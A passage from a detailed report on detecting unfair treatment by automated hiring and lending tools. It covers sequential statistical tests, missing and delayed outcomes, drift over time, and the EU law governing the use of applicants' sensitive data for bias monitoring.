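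The experiments are more encouraging. Chugg and colleagues trained models on credit, census and health insurance data, with gaps of about 3 points for credit and 6 for insurance. They compared betting with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. When they ran this test on each new batch without correction, it was faster than betting in a few cases, but only when its false alarm rate was above 50%. They had set α at 10% or less. When they divided α between the batches, the test was slower than betting. Betting's false alarm rate stayed within α, and it was almost always the fastest method for a given rate of false alarms.

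The comparison shows that betting beats a common misuse of an ordinary test and a crude fix for it. It doesn't include other methods designed for continuous checking, such as the uniform intervals from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria.

The method takes longer when one group applies less often. If several people from group A apply before the next one from group B, the gambler waits and bets on their average. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, she can bet only about once every 20 applications, so 225 rounds would take 4,500 applications. Allowing a tolerance also makes detection slower. To test for a gap above 5 points in either direction, the gambler splits her stake between two games and needs 40 times her starting stake in one of them. Even with the best λ, she would need about 1,100 rounds to detect the 10-point gap.

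Chugg and colleagues also let an auditor who runs out of data draw a random number to decide whether to raise an alarm. A final stake of 10, half of what an alarm normally requires, would give a 50% chance of one. The false alarm limit still holds, but an employer accused of discrimination could reasonably object to a finding that depended on a random draw.

The later the alarm comes, the more applicants the disparity harms. With a 10-point gap, about one in ten applicants from group B misses a place that the tool would have given them at group A's rate. If the alarm comes after 225 group B applicants, about 23 have already missed a place, and if it comes after 880, about 88 have.

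### Auditors who query the tool

An outside auditor may not have to wait for real applicants. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) simulate an auditor who submits stored profiles one at a time. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above 5 points and a gap of at most 5 points. The auditor stops and declares a violation if the larger gap fits 16 times better, or compliance if the smaller gap fits about five times better. Unlike the gambler, this auditor can conclude that a tool complies, although Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact error rate for these thresholds.

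They tested small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. Each audit ran 20 times with at most 4,000 queries. All the models in this table had gaps above the tolerance, and none of the runs wrongly cleared one:

| Measure | Real gap | Average queries | Violation found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
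| Favourable predictions | 17.1 points | 215 | 100% | 0% |
| Favourable predictions | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Favourable predictions | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 70% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 8.2 points | 2,492 | 30% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

An employer could easily detect a gap of 17 points but would have trouble detecting one of 9 points. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also measured the gap after using the whole query budget, and got the right answer 95% to 100% of the time. In the two hardest cases, the answer had to be right because the budget covered everyone in the pool that defined it, whereas an auditor of a live system never has the whole population.

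An auditor who can see more than a tool's decisions sometimes needs fewer queries to detect a disparity. A decision alone doesn't show how close someone was to the cut-off. When the auditor could see the raw values from which the model calculates its probabilities, the average number of queries needed to detect the 9.2-point gap fell from 2,349 to 708. Access to these values brought no such benefit for true positive rates. The audit that used them also measured the gap between the groups' average raw values rather than the gap in decisions, and two groups can have the same average but different shares above the cut-off.

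### More groups, fewer people in each

A tool may treat women and men alike on average, and younger and older people too, while rejecting older women unusually often. To find this, a monitor has to look at intersections, which are groups defined by several protected attributes at once. Two sexes, three age bands and six ethnic groups produce 36 intersections, so 1,000 applicants would average about 28 per intersection.

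In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a group must be for any result to show a statistically significant disadvantage. If a system rejects half of all people, a group of ten shows a significant disadvantage only if at least nine of its members are rejected. If the system rejects 90% of people, even a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members to show one. The hiring tool rejects 74%, so by a similar calculation a group of 28 would show a significant disadvantage only if the tool shortlisted two of its members or fewer, compared with about seven at the tool's overall rate.

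A fixed tolerance works badly for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 20 random train-test splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small group, the gap exceeded a 10-point threshold in roughly half of the splits, although the data were never sufficient to establish unfairness. For a large group, a small but statistically clear gap fell below the threshold. Their method uses an ordinary interval when every count is at least 30. For smaller groups, it starts with a neutral guess about the rates, updates it with the data, and reports a violation only if zero falls outside the central 95% of plausible values for the gap.

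This prevents many false alarms, but it doesn't help a small group that really is at a disadvantage. The method also tests each group separately at the 5% level, so 36 tests of a fair tool could produce nearly two false alarms. Comparing only the best- and worst-treated groups doesn't avoid the problem, because finding those groups still requires evaluating every group, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out.

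The choice of test can also affect how many decisions are needed. *FairTree* (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets for each of several conditions and looked for differences in a model's errors between two groups. In datasets of 500 people, one test had high power even when the smaller group had 100 members, while a permutation test had low power however the people were split between the groups.

Betting can also compare many groups. Chugg and colleagues put the groups in a row and bet on each neighbouring pair, so 36 groups need 35 games. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake in any game reaches 35/α, which is 700 at α = 0.05, compared with 20 for a single game. Because stakes grow by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold takes only about twice as long. The small size of each group is a much bigger problem than the number of comparisons. Betting on neighbours can also be slow if the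 rates fall gradually along the row, because the first and last groups may differ widely while each neighbouring pair differs only slightly.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) describes other ways to combine the stakes. Suppose there are ten games and each stake has grown to 1.5. The average is also 1.5, far below the 20 needed for an alarm, but the product is 58. If instead one stake is 30 and the other nine are 0.7, the product is only 1.2, because the nine small losses cancel most of the large gain. Multiplying therefore works well when many groups show a gap but badly when only one does. The paper's balanced test splits the money equally between the average and the product.

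Each test was run 1,000 times in simulations with 250 streams of data and α = 1%. When only a few streams had a problem, the product had raised no alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was about as fast as the average. When 75% of the streams had a problem, the product and the balanced test needed at most about 50 steps to raise an alarm, and the other methods took longer. The same pattern appeared with a medical image model in ten groups defined by body part and type of scan.

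This is an improvement, but it suits hospitals with steady streams of scans better than employers. The method expects a new observation from every group at every step, and rare intersections have too few cases for that. An alarm from the product also shows only that something is wrong, not which group is affected. Multiplying the stakes is safe only if the streams are independent, which they wouldn't be if the monitor compared every minority with the same majority applicants.

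### Small employers and pooled data

An employer with 200 applicants a year would take about three years to collect the 590 applications needed in the simplest case. By then the supplier may have replaced the model. If 50 such employers rented the same tool and pooled their records, they would reach 590 in about three weeks.

Researchers in education face a similar shortage. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that test sets in studies of university students rarely exceed 2,000 people and suggests pooling data from several sites. No published trial seems to have tested pooling with fairness monitors at small employers, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

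Adding up the records would be a mistake because the total could show a gap even if every employer treats both groups alike (Simpson's paradox). The gambler can avoid this by pairing only people who applied for the same post and carrying her stake over from one employer to the next, but gaps in opposite directions could still cancel out. The employers could instead keep separate stakes and use the balanced test, with each employer as a stream. This should detect a gap quickly if the underlying model causes the same gap everywhere. It could also detect a large gap caused by one employer's own settings, if that employer has enough applicants.

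A supplier that hosts the tool is best placed to pool the data, but it also has the most to lose from an alarm. Employers may not want to share records with competitors, and they would need a way to combine the figures without revealing individual applicants. An auditor who can query the tool directly could instead test it on thousands of prepared CVs. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details in the prompt can bring out bias, so such a test should use each employer's actual settings.

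A trial on real application records could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could replay records from employers of different sizes, one decision at a time, through a betting monitor, a CUSUM and a monitor with uniform intervals. In some copies of the records, they would randomly shuffle the group labels within each post to remove any link between group and decision, so every alarm would be false. In other copies, they would change enough decisions to create a known gap, then count how many people from the disadvantaged group had applied before each monitor raised an alarm. Somebody would still have to decide how small a gap is worth detecting. For an employer with 1,000 applicants a year and the running example's 60:40 split, the ordinary test can detect a 10-point gap in about seven months, but detecting a 5-point gap would take more than two years.

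## Late outcomes, missing outcomes and systems that change

The sample sizes above assume that every outcome is eventually known and that the tool stays the same while the data accumulate. Hiring and lending systems often meet neither condition. More applications reduce the effect of chance, but they don't show what happened to the people the tool rejected, and a long record can hide a recent change.

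### Outcomes that arrive late

Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds can't be measured until the outcome is known. That may take a month for a complication after surgery, a year for a new employee, or the two years before the COMPAS monitor could report anything. Collecting enough cases takes additional time. An employer with 1,000 applications a year needs 2.7 years to collect the 2,700 that an ordinary test needs to detect a 10-point gap in true positive rates. If it takes another year to judge the last applicants, the employer gets the result after 3.7 years and has to keep the records until then.

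Counting outcomes as they come in skews a monitor's results, because good and bad outcomes take different amounts of time. A borrower can default on a one-year loan after two months, but the bank usually has to wait the full year to be sure of repayment. Six months after the first loans, nearly every settled case would be a default. The usual solution is to give all cases the same deadline and leave out those that haven't reached it. Davis and colleagues, who followed surgical patients for 30 days, dropped the last three months of their data for this reason.

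The deadline for counting outcomes affects the result. A bank that counts defaults within five months gets an answer sooner than one that waits until the loan ends, but it misses everyone who defaults later. If borrowers in one group tend to default later, that group will look safer than it is.

Much of the theory of monitoring leaves out late and missing outcomes. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* acknowledges that people's reactions may lag behind decisions but treats the two as simultaneous for simplicity. Cano and colleagues describe a common textbook setting in which the bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid even when it refused the loan, which real banks never learn.

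### Outcomes that never arrive

The decision itself determines whose outcome anyone observes, which researchers call the selective labels problem. An employer is slightly better off than a bank, because someone could still check a rejected applicant's qualifications, while there is no record of whether a person denied a loan would have repaid it.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that measuring equal opportunity using only people with known outcomes always gives a gap of zero, so a monitor built this way could never raise an alarm. If the data contain only shortlisted people, the true positive rate is 100% in every group. In the running example, it would be 140 out of 140 for group A and 60 out of 60 for group B.

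An honest calculation has to allow for every possible number of qualified people among those the tool rejected. In group B, 60 of the 80 shortlisted people prove qualified, and nothing is known about the other 320. If none of the 320 is qualified, the true positive rate is 60/60, or 100%. If all of them are, it is 60/380, or 16%. For group A, with 140 qualified people on the shortlist and 420 rejected, the rate lies between 140/560, or 25%, and 100%. Assumptions narrow these ranges:

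| Assumption about rejected applicants | Rate for A | Rate for B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25–100% | 16–100% | −75 to +84 points |
| 10–20% of them are qualified in each group | 63–77% | 48–65% | −3 to +29 points |
| 10–20% are qualified, with the same share in both groups | 63–77% | 48–65% | +12 to +14 points |

Without an assumption about what share of the rejected people were qualified, the data don't show which group is worse off. Assuming that this share is the same in both groups gives a narrow range, but the range misses the true gap of 10 points. In the example, the shares differed slightly, at 14.3% of rejected people in group A (60 of 420) and 12.5% in group B (40 of 320). All of these ranges would be wider if they accounted for chance.

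### Filling the gap with predictions and assumptions

Lenders often predict the missing outcomes from the known ones, a practice called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as popular in credit. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in such predictions distort the measured rate:

measured true positive rate = true rate × (1 − r × e / q)

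Here r is the share of the group that the tool rejects, e is the predicted share of qualified people among those rejected minus the actual share, and q is the share of the whole group that counts as qualified after the predictions are added. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of the people rejected from group B are qualified, when 12.5% are. Then r = 0.8, e = −0.075 and q = 0.19, and the measured rate is 79% instead of 60%. If the predictions for group A are correct, its rate stays at 70%, and the monitor reports a 9-point gap in favour of group B. A model that underestimates how many rejected people in one group are qualified therefore makes the tool look fairer to that group. The model may well have learned this error from the same records that the tool learned from.

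To estimate the prediction error, Valdrighi and colleagues look at accepted people and give more weight to those who resemble the rejected ones. This depends on the missing-at-random assumption that, among people with the same recorded details, acceptance carries no further information about the outcome. A tool that decides only from the recorded file satisfies this assumption. But a tool with a fixed cut-off usually breaks a second condition, that everyone had some chance of acceptance. If the tool never accepts anyone with a score below 50, there are no accepted people to represent those who scored 30. When recruiters can overrule the tool, some people below the cut-off are accepted, but the recruiters may have chosen them for reasons that aren't in the file, which could break the missing-at-random assumption.

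Another approach is to state how wrong the missing-at-random assumption might be and report the resulting range of estimates. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) does this with 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. Only about a third ended in a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Some applicants with missing outcomes had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because they had a better one elsewhere.

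One study built a credit score and compared its errors for applicants above and below the median income. Assuming that applicants without a loan would have defaulted at the same rate as similar applicants with one, the average squared error was 24% larger for the lower-income group. The two groups' ranges of possible error began to overlap only when the default rate among applicants without a loan was allowed to be up to 1.69 times as high. Anyone who denies the disparity therefore has to argue for a difference at least that large. This gives a much better basis for a dispute than reporting a single number without stating the assumption behind it.

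The conclusion still depended on the measure. Rambachan and colleagues found almost no difference between the income groups in how well the score ranked risky applicants above safe ones, even before they relaxed the assumption.

A proxy outcome is a related fact available for everyone, such as whether a rejected borrower defaulted on another bank's loan. An employer might check whether rejected applicants found similar jobs elsewhere. This is inexpensive, but if other employers also discriminate against group B, capable people from that group will fail to find such jobs and the employer will wrongly count them as unqualified.

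Differences in leniency between human decision-makers can also help estimate missing outcomes. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied bail decisions in New York City, where courts assign judges to defendants more or less at random. They extrapolated from the most lenient judges to estimate how often defendants would miss court dates or face a new arrest if all were released. They found that a conventional risk score was 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for White defendants who posed the same actual risk.

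This is one of the most convincing corrections because cases really are assigned to decision-makers at random. But it needs many decision-makers who differ in strictness, and it assumes that the extrapolation holds. A company that sends every application through one tool with one cut-off has no lenient decision-makers to learn from.

Some conclusions can be drawn even when outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity. They derive a test of whether any values of the missing outcomes could make the current algorithm a defensible compromise between accuracy and fairness. If none could, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This would help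 someone who has to show that a better alternative exists. They are still developing the software and haven't published an application to real data.

### Accepting some people at random

The most direct remedy is to interview some of the people the tool rejects. Suppose the employer also interviews a random 5% of them, including 16 from group B. About two of the 16 would prove qualified, which suggests 40 among all 320 people rejected from group B. But with a sample this small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 123, so group B's true positive rate could be anywhere from 33% to 92%. Interviewing 100 of the 320 would narrow this to roughly 51% to 72%, but that is more people than the tool shortlisted from group B.

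Interviewing randomly chosen applicants is a mild burden. But to choose at random, a bank would have to lend to some people it expects to default, and a court would have to release some people it considers dangerous. If the number of places is fixed, each random choice also displaces someone with a higher score.

The employer may benefit, however. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) argue in *Hiring as Exploration* that a company that interviews only the types of people who did well before never learns about anyone else. They built a CV-screening algorithm that gives extra credit to candidates who might turn out much better than the records suggest, and tested it on a Fortune 500 company's recruiting data. In simulations where applicant quality changed over time, the algorithm also learned about the changes more effectively. But because it chooses candidates for their promise, a monitor couldn't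 treat them as a random sample of the rejected applicants without correcting for that choice.

### How a running average hides a change

Change causes trouble even for measures that don't need outcomes. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions with no gap between the groups, and then an update creates a gap of 20 points. After another 5,000 decisions, the average gap over the whole record is still only 6.7 points. In general, the average passes the tolerance T after

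m = n × T / (g − T)

further decisions, where n is the number of decisions before the change and g is the new gap. With a tolerance of 10 points, that takes another 10,000 decisions. If 40% of applicants come from group B and the update lowered their shortlisting rate by 20 points, about 800 people have lost a place by then. The longer a tool has behaved well, the longer its monitor takes to notice that it has stopped. Cano and colleagues show that the t-th outcome can move an average by at most 1/t, so after 10,000 decisions the next one can shift a shortlisting rate by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

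A sliding window solves this by using only the most recent decisions. The table shows the delay after the same update and the uncertainty of the measured gap, assuming a 60:40 split between the groups and shortlisting rates of about 30% and 20%:

| Data in the average | Decisions until the gap passes 10 points | Ordinary 95% interval | Pointwise interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 50 | ±17 points | ±43 points |
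| Last 1,000 | 500 | ±5 points | ±13 points |
| Last 10,000 | 5,000 | ±1.7 points | ±4 points |
| Everything | 10,000 | ±1.2 points | ±3 points |

A window of 100 reacts quickly but is nearly useless, because chance would produce a gap of more than 10 points in about a quarter of such windows even if the tool treated both groups alike. A window of 1,000 seems a sensible compromise for this example, but a small employer needs a year to fill it. The interval also describes the average gap over the window, which may already differ from the gap at the latest decision.

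An adaptive window has no fixed length. It grows while old and new data are similar and drops the old data when the two clearly differ. Davis and colleagues used one to decide when to update their surgical models, but it tracked prediction accuracy for all patients together and did not measure gaps between groups.

The cumulative sum described earlier also catches persistent changes, but it can miss brief ones. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested it on 21 combinations of model and dataset with a threshold of 10 points. Nine combinations exceeded the threshold at the start and triggered an alarm within two steps. Five started below it and triggered an alarm seven or eight steps into a simulated change. The other seven never triggered an alarm. In one of these, the gap rose from 1 point to about 13 but didn't stay high long enough. The experimenters chose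 the size of each change, so these counts can't be read as a detection rate.

A gap can also change while the tool stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when the share of positive outcomes changes within a group, some fairness measures stay fixed and others drift. Suppose better training raises the share of qualified people in group B from 25% to 40%, and the tool still shortlists 60% of the qualified and 6.7% of the unqualified. Group B's shortlisting rate rises from 20% to 28%, and the demographic parity gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but the gap in true positive rates stays at 10 points. An employer who monitored only shortlisting rates would wrongly credit the tool with an improvement that came from the change in applicants.

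### What a record can show about the future

However wildly a system changes, a monitor can still summarise its past outcomes exactly. The one that Cano and colleagues describe stores only the number of outcomes and their average, which it updates after each new outcome x:

new average = (x + (t − 1) × old average) / t

A monitor can't usefully bound a long-run rate without some assumption about how the system changes, because a coin that has only ever landed tails may still switch permanently to heads. The proof uses a family of such coins, each switching at a different time, and one that never switches. After 1,000 tails in a row, the long-run share of heads could be 0 or 1, so the only interval sure to contain the true share for every coin runs from 0 to 1. More data can't narrow the interval, because some coins always switch after the data ends.

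Monitoring is still useful, since a rejected applicant cares more about last month's decisions than about the system's long-run behavior. But a statement such as "the system is fair with 95% confidence" depends on an unstated assumption about change. An employer could replace part of that assumption with a contract that requires the supplier to announce every update and write the version number into each record. The monitor could then start a new count for each version, although the applicants could still change.

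A monitor that wrongly assumes a process is fixed can give a wrong long-run estimate with a narrow margin of error. Cano and colleagues imagine a process that uses one coin with a 90% chance of heads and another with a 10% chance, and switches between them very rarely. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. If the chance of a switch is 1 in 10,000 at each toss, the first 1,000 tosses will probably all use the same coin, and a monitor that assumes a fixed coin will report about 90% or 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. That estimate is right only for the coin in use. An employer has to decide whether an alarm should be about the system's current behavior or its long-run average.

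### Decisions that change the people

A system's decisions can change the population it serves. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* gives the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. If those speakers give up on the product, the company collects even less data about them and the service gets worse. A monitor that covered only current users would miss everyone who had left.

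The paper's main example is a bank whose loans affect credit scores. A borrower who repays gains a point, one who defaults loses a point, and a rejected applicant's score stays the same. The monitor tracks the difference between two groups' average scores. It uses a change function, a rule that gives the effect of each event on a group's average. In a group of N people, one repayment raises the average by 1/N and one default lowers it by the same amount. The monitor can't just average past applicants' scores, because the population has changed since then.

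To estimate the group's starting average, the monitor subtracts all earlier changes in the average from each score it observes, then averages the adjusted scores. It adds the changes back to estimate the current average. For example, in a group of ten people, the first applicant has a score of 6 and repays, which raises the group's average by 0.1. The second has a score of 4, which counts as 3.9, and defaults, which cancels the rise. The third has a score of 5. The estimate of the starting average is (6 + 3.9 + 5)/3, or about 4.97. Since the net change is zero, this is also the estimate of the current average.

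In the simulation, one bank maximised its profit while another also equalised the two groups' true positive rates (equal opportunity). The monitor's estimates matched the true gap in scores throughout and took 3 microseconds per event. In the long run, the profit-maximising bank produced the fairer distribution of scores. Equalising the rates can lead a bank to lend to more people in the disadvantaged group who are likely to default, and each default lowers the borrower's score. Earlier simulations had found this effect, but here a monitor detected it without knowing either bank's policy. A monitor that tracked only equal opportunity would have rated the bank that was widening the gap in scores as the fairer one.

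The monitor must be given the rule of change, which is very hard to do outside a simulation. Real credit scores depend on much more than one loan, and in hiring, nobody has a formula for how a rejection affects a person's later applications. If the rule is slightly wrong in the same direction each time, about half of the accumulated error ends up in the estimate. This error grows with every event, but the reported interval keeps shrinking and makes the estimate look increasingly precise.

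The intervals are also fairly wide. On a scale from 0 to 10, the paper's formula gives about ±1.9 points after 1,000 applicants from each group and ±0.6 after 10,000. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that the guarantee is only pointwise, meaning that it applies to each point in time separately, not to the whole run at once.

### Drift in hospitals and in property tax

The best long-run evidence of drift comes from Davis and colleagues' study of veterans' hospitals. Everyone in their data had an operation, so no outcomes were missing because a model had rejected a patient.

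Over ten years, the pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients. Updating the model improved predictions for both groups but didn't close the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models. Updating returned this gap to roughly its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for deaths, and didn't affect it for pneumonia.

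Other measures moved the opposite way. In the pneumonia model, the match between predicted and actual risk got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap between them narrowed. A monitor that reported only the gap would have shown this deterioration as progress, which is a good reason to show each group's figures too. Updating the model then helped men more, which kept the original gap in place. Women had only 9% of the operations, and the updates were designed to suit patients as a whole.

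Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without fully correcting for the number of tests. Even with 1.7 million operations, the quarterly numbers were too small to analyse any racial groups other than Black and White patients.

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) shows that a system's fairness can change while its outputs stay the same. It examines property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which revalues homes every three years and taxes owners on the result. The county had long valued cheaper homes too high relative to their sale prices. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home at half the price of another was valued about 38% higher relative to its price. By 2022 the figure had fallen to about 30%. Most of that improvement came while the 2017 valuations were still in force, because prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods nearly doubled while those in the most expensive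 rose by about a quarter.

The county then introduced a machine-learning model. In Chicago, it cut the over-valuation of cheaper homes by about half, although the statistical evidence is only moderately strong. In the southern suburbs, it made no measurable difference. The market had already corrected part of the problem, and then prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, which left the new valuations there too high. Liu concludes that audits should follow market movements instead of the calendar. A monitor that used only the county's valuations would have had no new data between updates. It would have needed sale prices, which exist only for homes that sold.

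Neither study involves hiring, and no comparable long-run study of a hiring tool seems to be public. The two studies show that drift happens in large, well-run systems and that its direction is hard to predict, but not how often it happens or how large it would be for job applicants.

### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement about missing outcomes could be tested fairly directly. A lender or a group of employers could accept a small random sample of the people their tool rejects and follow them for the full period. Researchers would hide the results from teams using reject inference, proxy outcomes and stated ranges, then check whose estimates included the true gap. If the ranges usually contained it and were narrow enough to show its direction, monitors could report equalized odds without random acceptance. If not, the equalized odds figures an employer reports without such a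 sample depend mostly on its assumptions.

Pooling would greatly reduce the number of people each employer has to check. To estimate group B's true positive rate to within about 5 points, a single employer like the one in the example would have to check roughly 210 of the 320 people it rejected from that group. Fifty such employers using the same tool could estimate one overall rate by checking about 600 people in total, or 12 each, because precision depends mainly on the number of people checked and hardly at all on their share of the total.

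The replay trial suggested for sample sizes could also test running averages and windows of several lengths for detecting drift, if suppliers released the dates of their updates along with the records. The records would also show how often gaps change without an update. Restarting the count with each version would catch much of the drift if most of it follows updates. If most of it comes from changes in the applicants, the employer needs a continuously moving window, even though the estimates will be less precise.

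## How a monitor can know who belongs to which group

Every rate calculated so far requires data on which applicants belong to group A and which to group B, and many employers' records lack it. Employers often know applicants' sex and age, but seldom their ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, and EU law restricts how they may find out.

### Which attributes count as sensitive

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, forbids organisations to collect, store or use "special categories" of personal data unless one of a few exceptions applies. These categories cover a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnic origin, religion or philosophical beliefs, politics and trade union membership, plus genetic data and biometric data that identify someone. Disability usually counts as health data.

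Sex and age aren't on the list, although the law forbids discrimination based on either. An employer therefore doesn't need one of the exceptions to use them, but they are still personal data, so it needs an ordinary legal basis and may keep only the data it needs. The legal problem is modest if groups A and B are women and men, but it can stop the monitoring altogether if they are ethnic groups.

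The rule on sensitive data still applies to guesses about someone's group. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. The case concerned publishing the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. An employer that estimates ethnic origin from surnames is therefore probably handling sensitive data, even when the estimate is wrong.

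He, Baranowska and colleagues argue in *Co-designing for Compliance* (February 2026) that the applicant's explicit consent is the only exception that could realistically cover a hiring tool already in use. They read the AI Act's own exception, in Article 10(5), as covering only the data sets used to train, validate and test a system before release. Consent has to be free, and an applicant who fears losing the job by refusing isn't choosing freely, so an employer generally can't rely on consent that applicants give to it directly.

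### What Article 4a allows

The law changed five months later. The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The first paragraph of Article 4a keeps the old permission, which covered only providers of high-risk systems. The second adds a permission for deployers of high-risk systems and for providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

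Both paragraphs allow the use of sensitive data only exceptionally, and only as far as detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it. Under the second paragraph, the bias must also be of a kind likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Six conditions apply to everyone, and they bear on a hiring monitor as follows:

| Condition | Consequence for a hiring monitor |
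|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | The employer has to explain why tests with invented CVs aren't enough |
| Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | The shortlisting tool must not be able to draw on the group labels |
| Strict, documented access for authorised people only | Recruiters shouldn't see the labels |
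| No other party receives or accesses the data | The employer can't simply pass the labels to an outside auditor or pool them with other employers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The monitor should keep totals and delete individual labels |
| Written reasons why the sensitive data were strictly necessary | The employer has to document its case for each use |

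The deletion rule suits group monitors well, because those Baumeister and colleagues built already discard each case after adding it to the totals. Equalized odds is harder to monitor under this rule, since the monitor has to keep each label until the outcome is known. The ban on access by other parties is a bigger obstacle, because much of the appeal of runtime monitoring was that an independent outsider could do it. On a plain reading, an outsider can't receive labels that an employer holds under Article 4a.

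The first condition could also cause disputes. An authority might say that an employer can test the tool by swapping names on invented CVs, and so doesn't need data on real people's ethnic origin. But that test shows only how the tool reacts to names, and would miss a rule that marks people down for something more common in one group, such as a foreign diploma.

### Whether it covers a system in use

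For deployers, the answer is very probably yes. The second paragraph names them and mentions no data set or stage of development. A deployer is by definition someone who uses a system, and the regulation's preamble justifies the change by noting that deployers' own actions can cause bias. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was less clear because it only extended the first paragraph to deployers. He and colleagues read that version as still limited to training, validation and testing data, but the final wording gives deployers a separate purpose and no longer supports this reading well.

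Providers of high-risk systems have a weaker case. They can rely only on the first paragraph, which ties the permission to the Act's rules on bias in development data, and the Act defines testing data as data that confirm a system's performance before release. The drafting history also weakens their case, because the Commission's 2021 draft of the old article covered "bias monitoring, detection and correction", but the adopted law left out "monitoring". The European Parliament's research service still quotes the draft wording (EPRS, 2025). A provider could argue, however, that post-market monitoring exists to check continued compliance with the Act's requirements, which include the rules on bias.

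The supplier of a hiring tool must carry out post-market monitoring, but it has a weaker claim to sensitive data than the employer, which has no duty under Article 4a to look for bias. This looks more like a drafting accident than a policy. For now, the safest arrangement is probably for the employer to calculate the rates and send the supplier only the totals, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals from those totals.

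### The objections

The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* supported the extension in principle, on the grounds that undetected bias may harm people more than the use of their data would. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. But the proposal had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The two bodies wanted the stricter test back, and the final text restored it. They also stressed that the rest of the GDPR still applies and that data protection authorities should supervise any use of the new article.

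Digital rights groups opposed it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, warns that the article will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development and use. It also objects to pseudonymisation as a safeguard, because advanced AI tools can often identify the person in a pseudonymised record. This is a serious problem for a hiring monitor, since a CV identifies most people even without a name. This risk is a good reason to keep the group label separate from the CV, which pseudonymisation alone doesn't do.

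In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*, the European Disability Forum (EDF) objects that organisations may now use data about someone's disability without asking them. It also objects that organisations largely decide how much data they need and whether they have kept to the limits. EDF fears that companies will use bias testing as a pretext for collecting valuable data such as recordings of sign language or atypical speech. That risk is real for developers training a model, but a monitor needs only one yes-or-no answer per applicant. The objection that organisations police themselves applies fully to monitors, and Article 4a does not require an outside check before an employer starts.

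A separate package of GDPR amendments is unlikely to change much here, because the exception the Commission proposed for AI covers sensitive data that an organisation did not aim to process, whereas monitoring involves looking for such data deliberately. Member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still have to negotiate with the Parliament.

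### Asking applicants through a third party

Article 4a permits an employer to hold the data but doesn't oblige applicants to supply them. The obvious way to collect them is a voluntary question on the application form, which costs almost nothing. But applicants may suspect that the recruiter will see their answers, which gives those with most to fear from discrimination the strongest reason to leave the question blank.

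He and colleagues propose having a trusted third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit organisation, ask people which groups they belong to. They designed their protocol with lawyers and with staff of the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. It relies on consent given to the third party, so it doesn't depend on Article 4a. The calculation uses secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques that let several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses these techniques to measure pay gaps.

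After applying, a candidate follows a link that carries a pseudonymous identifier instead of a name. On the linked page, which the third party runs, the candidate can state their ethnic origin or decline. The third party turns the answer into a number, say 2 for group B, or −1 for a refusal. It then draws a random number, say 7,351, sends the employer the sum, 7,353, and keeps −7,351. These two numbers, called shares, add up to 2, but neither reveals the answer alone. The third party deletes the original answer. Because the employer receives a share for every candidate, it can't tell who declined.

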